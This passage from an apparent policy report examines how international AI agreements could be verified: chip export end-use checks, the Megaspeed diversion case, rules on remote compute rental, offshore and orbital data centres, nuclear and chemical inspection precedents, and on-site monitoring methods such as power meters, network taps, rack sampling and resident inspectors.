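A US check on exported goods in another country normally starts with an export licence. The exporter names the final user, the address and the purpose, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can require the buyer to admit its officials as a condition of the licence. The bureau may also ask to check goods that needed no licence. Until November 2026 these included most AI chips sent to Malaysia and Singapore, and the buyers might never have promised to let officials in.

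The bureau then needs the host government's consent. A friendly government may give it with little formality. In China, the commerce ministry has to approve each visit and sends its own officials along. At the site, the visiting officer checks that the buyer exists, compares serial numbers with the shipping papers and asks what the equipment is for. The officer has no power to force open a locked room.

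If the host government or the buyer refuses a check, the bureau can restrict the buyer's future trade. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, the bureau can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it can start moving the company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. In December 2022 the bureau took 25 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List because China had allowed the checks, and blacklisted nine Russian ones because Russia had not. The threat has little effect on a company that already has all the American chips it wants.

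The bureau is also very small for this job. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. It completes somewhat more than a thousand checks a year, but these cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so the total is a poor measure of visits to AI sites.

With so few officers, the United States relies on host countries to do much of the monitoring. In March 2025 it asked Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times. He said the aim was to make sure that servers reached the intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. The rule gives Malaysian customs grounds to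 stop a shipment, but it does not provide for inspections inside data centres.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023. According to The New York Times, its Malaysian subsidiary quickly bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions. According to MEXC, which relayed a Bloomberg investigation, customs records later showed imports of 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion by November 2025, with more than half of the hardware from Nvidia's Blackwell line.

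US investigators suspect that Megaspeed sent some of these chips on to China. They have also looked into who really owns the company. Since October 2023, any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence to buy such chips anywhere in the world, so if Megaspeed were secretly Chinese-controlled, its purchases could have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

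The amount of hardware was suspicious in itself. At 1.5 kW per chip:

136,000 × 1.5 kW ≈ 204 MW

Megaspeed's largest site by far, in a Bridge Data Centres complex in Malaysia, had 68.4 MW set aside for it. That is a third of what Megaspeed's imported chips would need if they all drew as much power as H100s. Blackwells generally need more, so the real shortfall was probably larger. Megaspeed had other sites, and a company may buy chips before it has anywhere to plug them in. But Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* says this mismatch between imports and declared capacity was one of the things officials noticed.

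Several groups then visited sites. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials inspected one in Malaysia in late 2024, and a letter from Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, mentions that US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes in a Malaysian data centre. The chips may have been boxed because installation was delayed, but boxed chips are also easy to ship elsewhere.

According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The statement does not give the check's location or result. The presence of Singaporean police suggests that the agents went to Megaspeed's premises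 in Singapore, where they could have examined papers and questioned managers. But most of the servers were in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Singaporean police have no authority.

Nvidia made its own visits, including several in 2025. That autumn, its staff saw many servers at the Bridge complex but only a few thousand Blackwells across Megaspeed's data centres, although Megaspeed had probably imported tens of thousands. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the number in storage matched the number missing from the data centres. Without that comparison, Nvidia's public assurance that the chips were "where they are supposed to be" is hard to evaluate. Imports also continued despite the "no sell" list, as customs records include another batch in about November 2025. Distributors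 could still have supplied Megaspeed with servers they already had.

Megaspeed denies breaking any law. According to Thairath Online, Nvidia has maintained that Megaspeed is owned and run entirely outside China, with no Chinese shareholders, and that its cloud business is permitted. Thairath Online also reports that Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers.

In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that another cloud company, Zenlayer of Los Angeles, had taken over all of Megaspeed's capacity. This may have solved the problem for Bridge as the landlord, but Megaspeed's servers were presumably moved, and an overseer would now have to find them. Nvidia would not say whether it knew of the change.

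The case became a public scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's Jensen Huang admitted to an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang. She is not related to him and had left Megaspeed in August 2025. US officials suspect her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which China rejects. The affair is not evidence of chip smuggling, but it makes Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed less reassuring, and Nvidia already had a commercial interest in the customer it was inspecting.

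Megaspeed responded by hiring an American law firm to take a census of its chips, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, seven in all. The department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not find that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The Justice Department's criminal investigation continues, as does one that Singapore began in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. In AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country had questioned Alice Huang and released her because it found no basis for prosecution.

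After two years of investigation, nobody has published an account of where all 136,000 chips are. The blacklisting will not produce one, since it only stops new purchases, and it may make existing chips harder to track. Malaysia has advised its data centres not to host or serve the seven companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026), so servers may be moved from known data centres to unknown ones. A freeze on moving the servers until someone had counted them would have helped an overseer more, but only the host governments could have ordered it.

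### Renting computing power from abroad

A developer that can rent chips in another country does not need to smuggle them. It can open an account with a cloud company, send its data over the internet, train a model on the chips there and download the weights, without shipping goods or sending anyone abroad. Some developers still send people. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models home.

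Until late 2026 such rentals were largely legal, and Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, called them a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the chips. They also saw an advantage for overseers, because cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off at once, which is impossible with a chip that has left the country.

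The Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close the gap in November. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chip sellers and data centres must investigate their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. Recommender systems for shops and social media are exempt.

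Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This limit is fairly low, at about 1.1 MW of IT power. At half their peak speed, 760 H100s would take a month to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than eight years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing one customer's work among linked sites. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips.

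Renting from several unconnected companies is harder to catch. Some experts whom Tang and Tran consulted estimated that catching a job split across ten clusters would require a threshold about ten times lower. Here that would mean 76 H100s. At that level, cloud companies would have to scrutinise many universities and start-ups and compare customers' behaviour across accounts. Almost all the people who lost privacy would be doing nothing wrong. It might be better to keep the threshold and make cloud companies verify who is behind each large account, since a developer that rents through ten front companies still has to pay for all ten accounts.

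Enforcement again depends on future sales. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or face restrictions on later exports. The rule also requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. The bureau can use these licences to demand access for inspectors. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. By late November, Nvidia had reportedly stopped shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

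Export controls do not clearly cover the rental of chips inside the United States, because nobody exports anything to a foreign data centre. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring cloud services clearly under export control, but the bill has not passed the Senate, so it gives the Bureau of Industry and Security no new power.

### The Gulf campuses

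The United States has had the most control over foreign sites where it negotiated before the chips were shipped. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements on large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. G42, an Emirati technology company, is the builder of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centres. OpenAI and Oracle are the operators of the first large project there, the 1 GW Stargate UAE. In Saudi Arabia the main developer is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up. Musk's xAI agreed in November 2025 to use a planned 500 MW site there.

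That month the Commerce Department also authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 does a little over twice the work of an H100, so each company could install roughly as much computing as Huawei has at Horinger. In return, both had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had earlier promised to align its security rules with American ones and prevent diversion.

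The companies, the planned power and the limit on chips are public, but US law generally keeps the licences confidential. The governments' announcements do not specify whether American officials may enter the halls, how much notice they must give or whether they may see what customers are running. Licences often include a right to check the goods, and these probably do too, but an outsider cannot confirm it. The arrangements give third countries such as China no role, so they would be of little use for verifying a treaty.

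An American operator is probably a more dependable safeguard than occasional visits from inspectors. Its staff are in the building every day, and the US government can order it to keep records and report missing equipment. However, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that local law may let a host government compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations, and that dependence on these sites would give it leverage in a dispute. War is another risk. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. After such an attack, inspectors might be unable to visit for months or to tell destroyed chips from missing ones.

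### HavenCo and data embassies

Some people have tried to put computers where no government could reach them. The best-known attempt was HavenCo, a company that opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime gun platform about 12 km off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former army major, had occupied the platform in 1967 and declared it an independent principality. HavenCo promised to host customers' servers out of reach of courts and regulators, although it banned a few kinds of content, such as child abuse images and spam.

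HavenCo attracted perhaps a dozen customers, mostly online casinos. Its internet connections were slow and unreliable. One of its founders left in 2002 after falling out with the Bates family, who took over what remained, and the service went offline in 2008. Its claim to be beyond British law was also weak, because no state recognises Sealand and Britain had extended its territorial waters in 1987 far enough to include the platform.

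Britain never had to raid HavenCo. In his detailed history of the company, law professor James Grimmelmann shows that it depended heavily on the outside world for bandwidth, supplies and business. Its customers also had homes and bank accounts in ordinary countries, where courts could order them to produce their data. An AI site would depend on the outside world even more. A platform running fewer than 700 H100s on a 1 MW diesel generator would burn about 6,000 litres of fuel a day and need regular deliveries by tanker. Its chips would also have to come from a supplier subject to some government's export rules.

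"Data embassies" have a much firmer legal basis, because the host agrees to stay out. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in a government data centre in Luxembourg. A treaty the two countries signed in 2017 bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the Estonian area without Estonia's permission. Estonia wanted to be able to keep its public services running through an invasion or cyberattack. Monaco has made a similar arrangement.

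Estonian law applies to the Estonian servers in Luxembourg, and Estonia can inspect them whenever it wants. But a third party would need Estonia's consent, and probably Luxembourg's too. This would matter if states extended the arrangement to commercial AI. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments have data centres in the kingdom under their own law and, in one version, would apply foreign law to private customers' data in a Saudi company's data centre. An AI treaty should state that such premises are open to its inspectors and name the government responsible for admitting them, because otherwise the host and guest states could each refer inspectors to the other.

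### At sea and in orbit

A data centre at sea is under some state's authority unless nobody has registered it. Within 12 nautical miles (22 km) of the coast, it is in the coastal state's territory. Out to 200 nautical miles (370 km), the coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and fixed installations used for economic purposes. On the high seas, a ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and other states generally need that country's permission to board. But any state's warship may stop and board a ship without a nationality to check it.

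An owner could register a floating data centre in a country with few AI rules and little interest in inspections. The United States already has agreements with Liberia, Panama and several other popular flag states that let it board ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. Under the Liberian agreement, the United States may assume it has permission if Liberia has not answered within two hours. An AI treaty could include the same rule, although inspectors would still have to find the ship. A large training cluster at sea would need a great deal of power and, for most purposes, a cable or satellite link, and the link's owner would be a useful witness.

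Similar registration rules apply to objects in orbit. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state must authorise and continually supervise its companies' activities in space, and the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction over it. A later convention requires states to tell the United Nations the object's orbit and general function. The stated function can be as vague as "communications", so the entry might not mention AI chips.

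Companies have begun testing and planning data centres in orbit. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025, and SpaceX applied to American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbiting data centres. A single H100 is far short of a frontier cluster, and large orbital sites are still only plans. Hiding one would be extremely difficult, because launches are conspicuous and several countries track satellites, but visiting one would be nearly impossible. The Outer Space Treaty gives states a right to visit each other's stations on the Moon, with advance notice, but not satellites in orbit. An overseer would have to inspect the satellites before launch and then rely on ground stations and the operator's records.

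### Aum Shinrikyo's sheep station

A private group can also buy a remote site in a foreign country and use it openly as something else. In 1993, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, acquired Banjawarn, a sheep station in the Western Australian outback larger than Greater London.

Australian officials had an early warning. In September 1993 the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, flew to Perth with about two dozen followers and a lot of excess baggage. Customs officers searched the baggage and found undeclared chemicals and laboratory equipment. They confiscated some of it, and a court fined two members for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft. Australia later refused Asahara another visa. But nobody followed the group to the station to find out why it wanted the equipment, and the group sold the property in 1994.

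The Australian Federal Police searched Banjawarn only after the Tokyo attack, months after the group's members had left. The police found a laboratory and the remains of sheep, and tests detected residues indicating that the group had used sarin there. Australia had full authority over the land and could have sought a warrant at any time, with no foreign government blocking an inspection.

The customs officers had treated the baggage as a transport offence, and the fines settled it. They had no reason to connect the baggage with a land purchase in another part of the state, and no routine for asking the Japanese police about the buyers. An overseer could set up such a routine for AI equipment fairly cheaply. Customs officers who found undeclared servers would send the importer's name to the keeper of the site register, and to their counterparts in the importer's home country, before closing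 the case.

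## Inspecting a site and monitoring it afterwards

A right of entry is useful only if the evidence is still there when inspectors arrive. In two large arms-control systems, states have agreed in advance how much warning a visit requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can decide on its own to send inspectors to many places at a day's notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, another state has to demand the visit, and up to five days can pass between the first warning and inspectors getting inside.

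### Nuclear inspections at a day's notice

The IAEA's routine inspections concentrate on places where a state has declared nuclear material. States drew up an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, after the agency missed a secret weapons programme. According to IAEA guidance, the protocol also lets inspectors ask to see any building on a nuclear site, other locations the state has listed and, with limits, any place the agency chooses.

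The agency normally gives the government at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a site need to give only two hours' notice to see another building there. In exceptional circumstances they can give less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

The right to visit any place has limits. At a location the state has not declared, inspectors begin by taking environmental samples, typically by wiping surfaces with a cloth to pick up any uranium particles. They may look around and take other measurements only if the samples don't settle the question. A state that can't let them in may satisfy the agency at an adjacent location instead. Starting with samples suits nuclear work, which leaves traces that are very hard to clean away. Computing leaves no such traces, so an AI treaty would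 have to let inspectors look inside from the start.

Other rules help keep inspections a surprise. If a state doesn't reject a proposed inspector within three months, the inspector counts as accepted. The state must then issue a multiple-entry visa valid for at least a year, because applying for a visa before each trip would reveal the visit. Officials may accompany inspectors but may not delay them. In the United States, however, the government must send the site's owner or operator a written notice as soon as possible after the agency asks for access, according to CounselStack, so a company could learn of a visit almost a day ahead.

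An operator given a day's notice of an inspection would have little time to move a large cluster but plenty to stop a training run and delete the logs. An AI treaty should therefore require the operator to preserve all records as soon as it receives notice, and inspectors would need some record outside the operator's control to check that it did.

### Challenge inspections

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The treaty text, reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets deadlines in hours from the inspection team's arrival in the country.

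| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| at least 12 hours before arrival | the inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
| within 12 hours of arrival | the state starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| within 36 hours | the team reaches the edge of the site |
| within 108 hours | the team gets inside |

Most of the wait between 36 and 108 hours is for the two sides to negotiate the site's boundary. Most declared facilities already have a settled boundary, so the team must reach it within 24 hours and can enter after a briefing of up to three hours. The state can therefore keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for four times as long as a declared one, although undeclared sites are the main reason for having challenge inspections. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

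While they wait, inspectors watch the exits and may check departing goods vehicles, but not people or private cars. At a data centre, this would probably be enough to notice racks leaving on a lorry, but it would not stop data from leaving on a portable drive or over a network cable. To cover data too, inspectors would need recording equipment on the cables before the challenge was made.

Once inspectors are inside, managed access rules let the host protect secrets without preventing inspectors from answering their question. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask inspectors to choose a random selection of buildings rather than see them all. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it keeps from view has nothing to do with chemical weapons, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

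These measures need changing for AI, because the computers are what the inspector has come to examine. A chemical inspector can usually examine a reactor vessel without seeing the computer next to it, but an AI inspector learns very little if the host covers the racks and logs everyone off. A workable rule would let the host blank the screens that show code but require it to keep the chips' serial numbers and the power meters visible.

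### Why no state has asked for one

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022), no state had requested a challenge inspection in the 25 years since the convention took effect, and nobody has publicly reported a request since.

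The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Tucker's account of an expert workshop gives several reasons why states hold back. A request has political consequences, it may reveal an intelligence source, and the accused state may retaliate by requesting an inspection in return.

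Syria was the hardest test of challenge inspections. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of military strikes, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, and by 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks and doubts about its declaration. Still, no member requested a challenge inspection. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, members thought a challenge was too politically risky and worried that a failed first attempt would damage the procedure. They had also created a stronger power for Syria, under which inspectors would visit any site a member named and the OPCW's Executive Council could not block the visit, but no member used it.

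The OPCW's director-general instead set up two special teams with Syria's consent. The teams could start work, but they depended on what Syria and later Russia would support, which left them open to accusations of bias.

The main obstacle to an ordinary challenge is that a government has to make the accusation. The OPCW (2025) reminded its members that its own staff cannot begin an investigation. The voting rule is less of an obstacle, because the council can block a challenge only by a three-quarters majority. Inspectors also face practical obstacles. In May 2022, 27 of the 193 members had given no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 111 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use.

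An AI treaty should make short-notice visits routine, so that a visit doesn't imply an accusation. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, did this by allowing each side up to 18 inspections a year. Alternatively, a technical body could choose the sites, as the IAEA does. Challenge inspections would still be useful as a backup, but if a treaty relied on them to find hidden sites, inspectors might never find any.

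### What inspectors would do at a data centre

Suppose an owner has declared two halls with 1,000 racks, each holding 32 H100s. Those 32,000 chips need about 48 MW of IT power.

Inspectors would first check the building's layout by measuring the walls and comparing them with the owner's plans and with satellite images. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how IAEA inspectors already verify the layout of nuclear facilities, and the method carries over well. A room missing from the plans may only be used for storage, so inspectors would also follow the cables from the substation and the pipes from the cooling units to see where they end, because a room full of chips needs thick cables and a lot of cooling.

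Next they read the meters. If the site takes 60 MW from the grid, cooling and other overheads use 10 MW, and the two declared halls use 44 MW:

60 − 10 − 44 = 6 MW unaccounted for

At 1.5 kW per chip, 6 MW could run 4,000 H100s. Inaccurate meters and losses in electrical transformers might explain part of the gap, but the owner should be able to account for the rest.

The inspectors would then count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the chip registry. Labels can be wrong, so they would also check some chips' digital signatures, as in location verification, and open a few servers to see what is inside.

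Interviews help to explain discrepancies. A technician can say when the last large delivery came and which rooms she has never entered. Tucker lists several practical lessons that Britain learned from trial challenge inspections at its own government sites. Inspectors should check what the host tells them against audit trails, such as the paperwork that domestic law already requires. Hosts who don't know an answer should find it instead of guessing. When a host seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected it of steering them. The British concluded that inspectors could be given some form of access to any building, however sensitive. That is encouraging, although the hosts in these trials had no treaty violations to hide.

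None of these steps requires an inspector to see code, training data or weights. Together, they let inspectors learn a lot about the hardware on the day of the visit, but little about what the chips computed the month before.

### How many racks to check

If it takes 15 minutes to check a rack properly, one team would need 250 hours to check all 1,000 racks, about three times the 84 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Checking a random sample of the racks would be much quicker.

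Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 racks are not as declared, perhaps because they hold more chips or newer ones. The first rack that inspectors pick has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being in order. If it is, 949 of the remaining 999 are also in order, and so on. The chance that 57 checks all miss the 50 bad racks is:

950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 894/944 ≈ 0.05

So 57 checks, which take about 14 hours, have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad rack. Finding smaller violations takes far more checks.

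| Racks not as declared, out of 1,000 | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 57 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

Ten racks hold 320 H100s, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about ten weeks. A sample of 57 racks would have only a 45 per cent chance of including any of those ten. To find 50 bad racks among 10,000, inspectors would need to check about 580, so a treaty meant to catch a fixed number of chips must allow longer visits to larger sites.

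The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the racks themselves, at random, and that nobody can alter a rack between the choice and the check. It also assumes that an inspector always recognises a bad rack. If she recognises only half of them, she needs about 115 checks instead of 57. The list of racks must also be complete. A rack in an undeclared room can't be sampled, so inspectors should finish their tour of the building before they draw the sample.

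### Monitoring between visits

Equipment left at the site can monitor it during the weeks when no inspector is there. Some of this technology is decades old, and some exists only as designs.

| Method | What it shows | What it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | whether someone has opened a rack or room | almost nothing | in use at nuclear sites |
| Cameras | movements of people and equipment | the layout and staff routines | in use at nuclear sites |
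| Power meters | when the chips are working, and roughly how hard | patterns of work | the meters exist, but interpreting them needs research |
| Network taps | whether data traffic fits the declared use | models, data and code, unless the tap releases only coded records | mostly designs, which could fit existing chips |
| Security features in chips | which programs and models the chips ran | models, data and code, if the protection fails | some features are common, but states could probably defeat them |
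| Rerunning declared work | whether the work happened as described | models, data and code, to the cluster that repeats it | needs research and specially secured clusters |

A seal shows that someone has been in, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Seals work well on nuclear containers that stay shut for years. They are awkward on working servers, because parts in a large cluster can fail every few hours and it would be impractical for staff to wait for an inspector before each repair. Seals would be more practical on empty halls, spare servers and monitoring equipment. A camera could record which working racks staff open.

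A power meter can show that a supposedly idle hall is in use, but it cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one of the same size.

Security features built into chips offer the most detail. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software carries an approved signature. Confidential computing encrypts data while the chip works on it, and can produce a signed statement of which software is running. Baker and colleagues think these features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. But an inspecting state would have to trust a chip that its rival's companies may have designed, and older chips without secure features might need to be replaced.

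Inspectors can test the operator's account of a training run by having part of it repeated. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals and keeps the data and code used between them. The inspectors choose one interval at random, and that part of the run is repeated on a cluster that both sides have secured. If the result matches the next saved copy, the operator's description of that interval was probably true. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, repeating 1 per cent would take 760 H100s about a month.

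The match is rarely exact, because chips running in parallel can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, and they need tests for code or data that someone has designed to pass the check. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

Even a perfect match proves only that the declared work took place, so the inspectors must also ask whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the site did. Running at full theoretical speed for 30 days, 10,000 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose that the operator declares runs totalling 1.0 × 10²⁵, or 39 per cent of that maximum. This is believable, since Meta reported efficiencies of 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3. But if the chips really ran at 43 per cent:

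0.43 × 2.6 × 10²⁵ − 1.0 × 10²⁵ ≈ 10²⁴ operations unaccounted for

Ordinary variation in efficiency could hide a training run of the largest size the draft treaty would allow. Better models of how much power a given job should use would reduce the amount of computing that could be hidden this way.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent design for a network tap. The device sits on the cables between a cluster and the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short string of digits that works like a fingerprint. It changes if the data changes, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it.

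The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors can pick some of the hashes and require the operator to put the corresponding data into a secure facility, which tests whether the traffic fits the declared work. If the operator has altered or deleted any of that data, the hashes will not match. The hashes would provide the outside record that a short-notice inspection needs.

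Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side built. Simple optical parts split the light in the cable, so the operator sees every signal sent to the inspectors and can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. To stop the operator from hiding messages in the outgoing traffic, the device overwrites the parts of each data packet that could vary freely and evens out the timing. It fills the gaps with random numbers that both sides help to generate, so neither can choose them.

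The operator has to store a lot of data. A single 100-gigabit-per-second connection, a typical size at the edge of a data centre, carries about 1,000 terabytes a day when full. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is a tiny fraction of the price of a large cluster.

The design aims to stop the results of a forbidden computation from leaving unnoticed, but it does not stop the computation itself. It works only if guards or cameras ensure that no other cable, radio link or portable drive carries data out. Further taps between the chips could observe the computation, and the team is working on those separately. The design does not cover undeclared data centres.

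### Combining six layers

Baker and colleagues group verification methods into six layers. The three technical layers are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters combined with rerunning declared work. The other three rely on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Satellite images and public information supplement these layers. The scheme covers only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it would not detect a small research cluster.

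Each full layer should be able to provide meaningful evidence by itself, and the layers should fail for different reasons. If each of the six had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and all were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98 per cent

Real layers would be less independent than that, because a government that controls a site's guards, staff and suppliers could weaken several at once. Taps and meters cover only the buildings where inspectors have installed them. If someone hides an entire data centre, the overseer depends mostly on chip records, intelligence and people who reveal it.

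The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues judge that an operator could probably get around the technical layers until engineers solve a list of research problems, though they found a plausible approach to each. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The five years begin only when governments pay for the work.

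A treaty might be needed before the technology to verify it is ready. For that case, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on human inspectors, who would have continuing physical access to the chips in every monitored facility. They would first establish whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. As tamper-resistant features in chips improved, inspections could become less frequent and operators could use their chips more freely. Nuclear verification also developed in steps, and Baker found that all its strongest systems had replaced weaker ones. It is therefore reasonable to start with an incomplete system, provided that nobody mistakes it for a finished one.

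### Resident inspectors

A natural way to provide continuing access is to station inspectors at the site permanently, as regulators already do in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They have an office on the site and the right to go anywhere in the plant without warning. The commission moves them after several years so that they don't become too close to the staff.

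In American slaughterhouses, government inspectors examine the animals before slaughter and every carcass afterwards. A plant cannot legally sell its meat without their approval, so they can stop production by withholding it. An inspector stationed at an AI site would need a comparable power, such as the right to suspend a training run if the operator disconnects a network tap.

Both precedents also include conspicuous failures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid over a period of years, while inspectors were based at the plant. In 2008 an undercover video from a slaughterhouse in Chino, California, showed workers forcing sick cattle to their feet, and the company recalled 143 million pounds of beef. Inspectors had been on the premises but had not seen the abuse.

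Unlike a meat inspector, who can see a diseased carcass, a resident inspector at an AI site could not tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one by walking the aisles. She would be more useful for protecting the other evidence. She could replace seals after repairs, check that nobody had moved a camera, watch deliveries and get to know the technicians.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty offers a less intrusive model. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory in Votkinsk and checked large loads leaving through its gates, but did not go through the workshops. Soviet, later Russian, inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah. An AI treaty could similarly station inspectors at the loading dock and beside the network taps, and admit them to the data halls only for scheduled or random checks. This looks like the best arrangement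 for a treaty between rivals, though a domestic regulator could reasonably ask for wider access.

Cost limits how many sites can have residents. A post staffed day and night needs about five people:

99 sites × 5 = 495 inspectors

That would cover every site in Epoch AI's directory with one post each, which is affordable for an industry of this size. Covering the 2,000 or more European data centres above the 500 kW threshold would take at least 10,000 people. Resident inspectors therefore make sense at the largest sites, with random visits to the rest.

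### Theft of secrets by inspectors

The most serious objection to inspections is that inspectors could steal what they came to check. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. A Chinese or American developer would be right to expect a rival's intelligence service to at least try to recruit an inspector.

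Existing treaties reduce the risk with rules about people and documents. States can reject individual inspectors. A challenge inspection team cannot include citizens of the state that demanded the visit or the state it is visiting, and it cannot keep irrelevant material. The IAEA will examine particularly sensitive design information at the site and leave it there under seal. States have accepted the remaining risk for nuclear plants, and Baker thinks AI inspections could become similarly tolerable if engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing data.

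Human inspectors remember what they see, as Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*. Code can do the checking instead, and both sides can read it beforehand to make sure it releases only the agreed answer. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined demonstrated this by inspecting each other's code and running it on private data from more than one organisation, without any of them having to reveal its data to the others.

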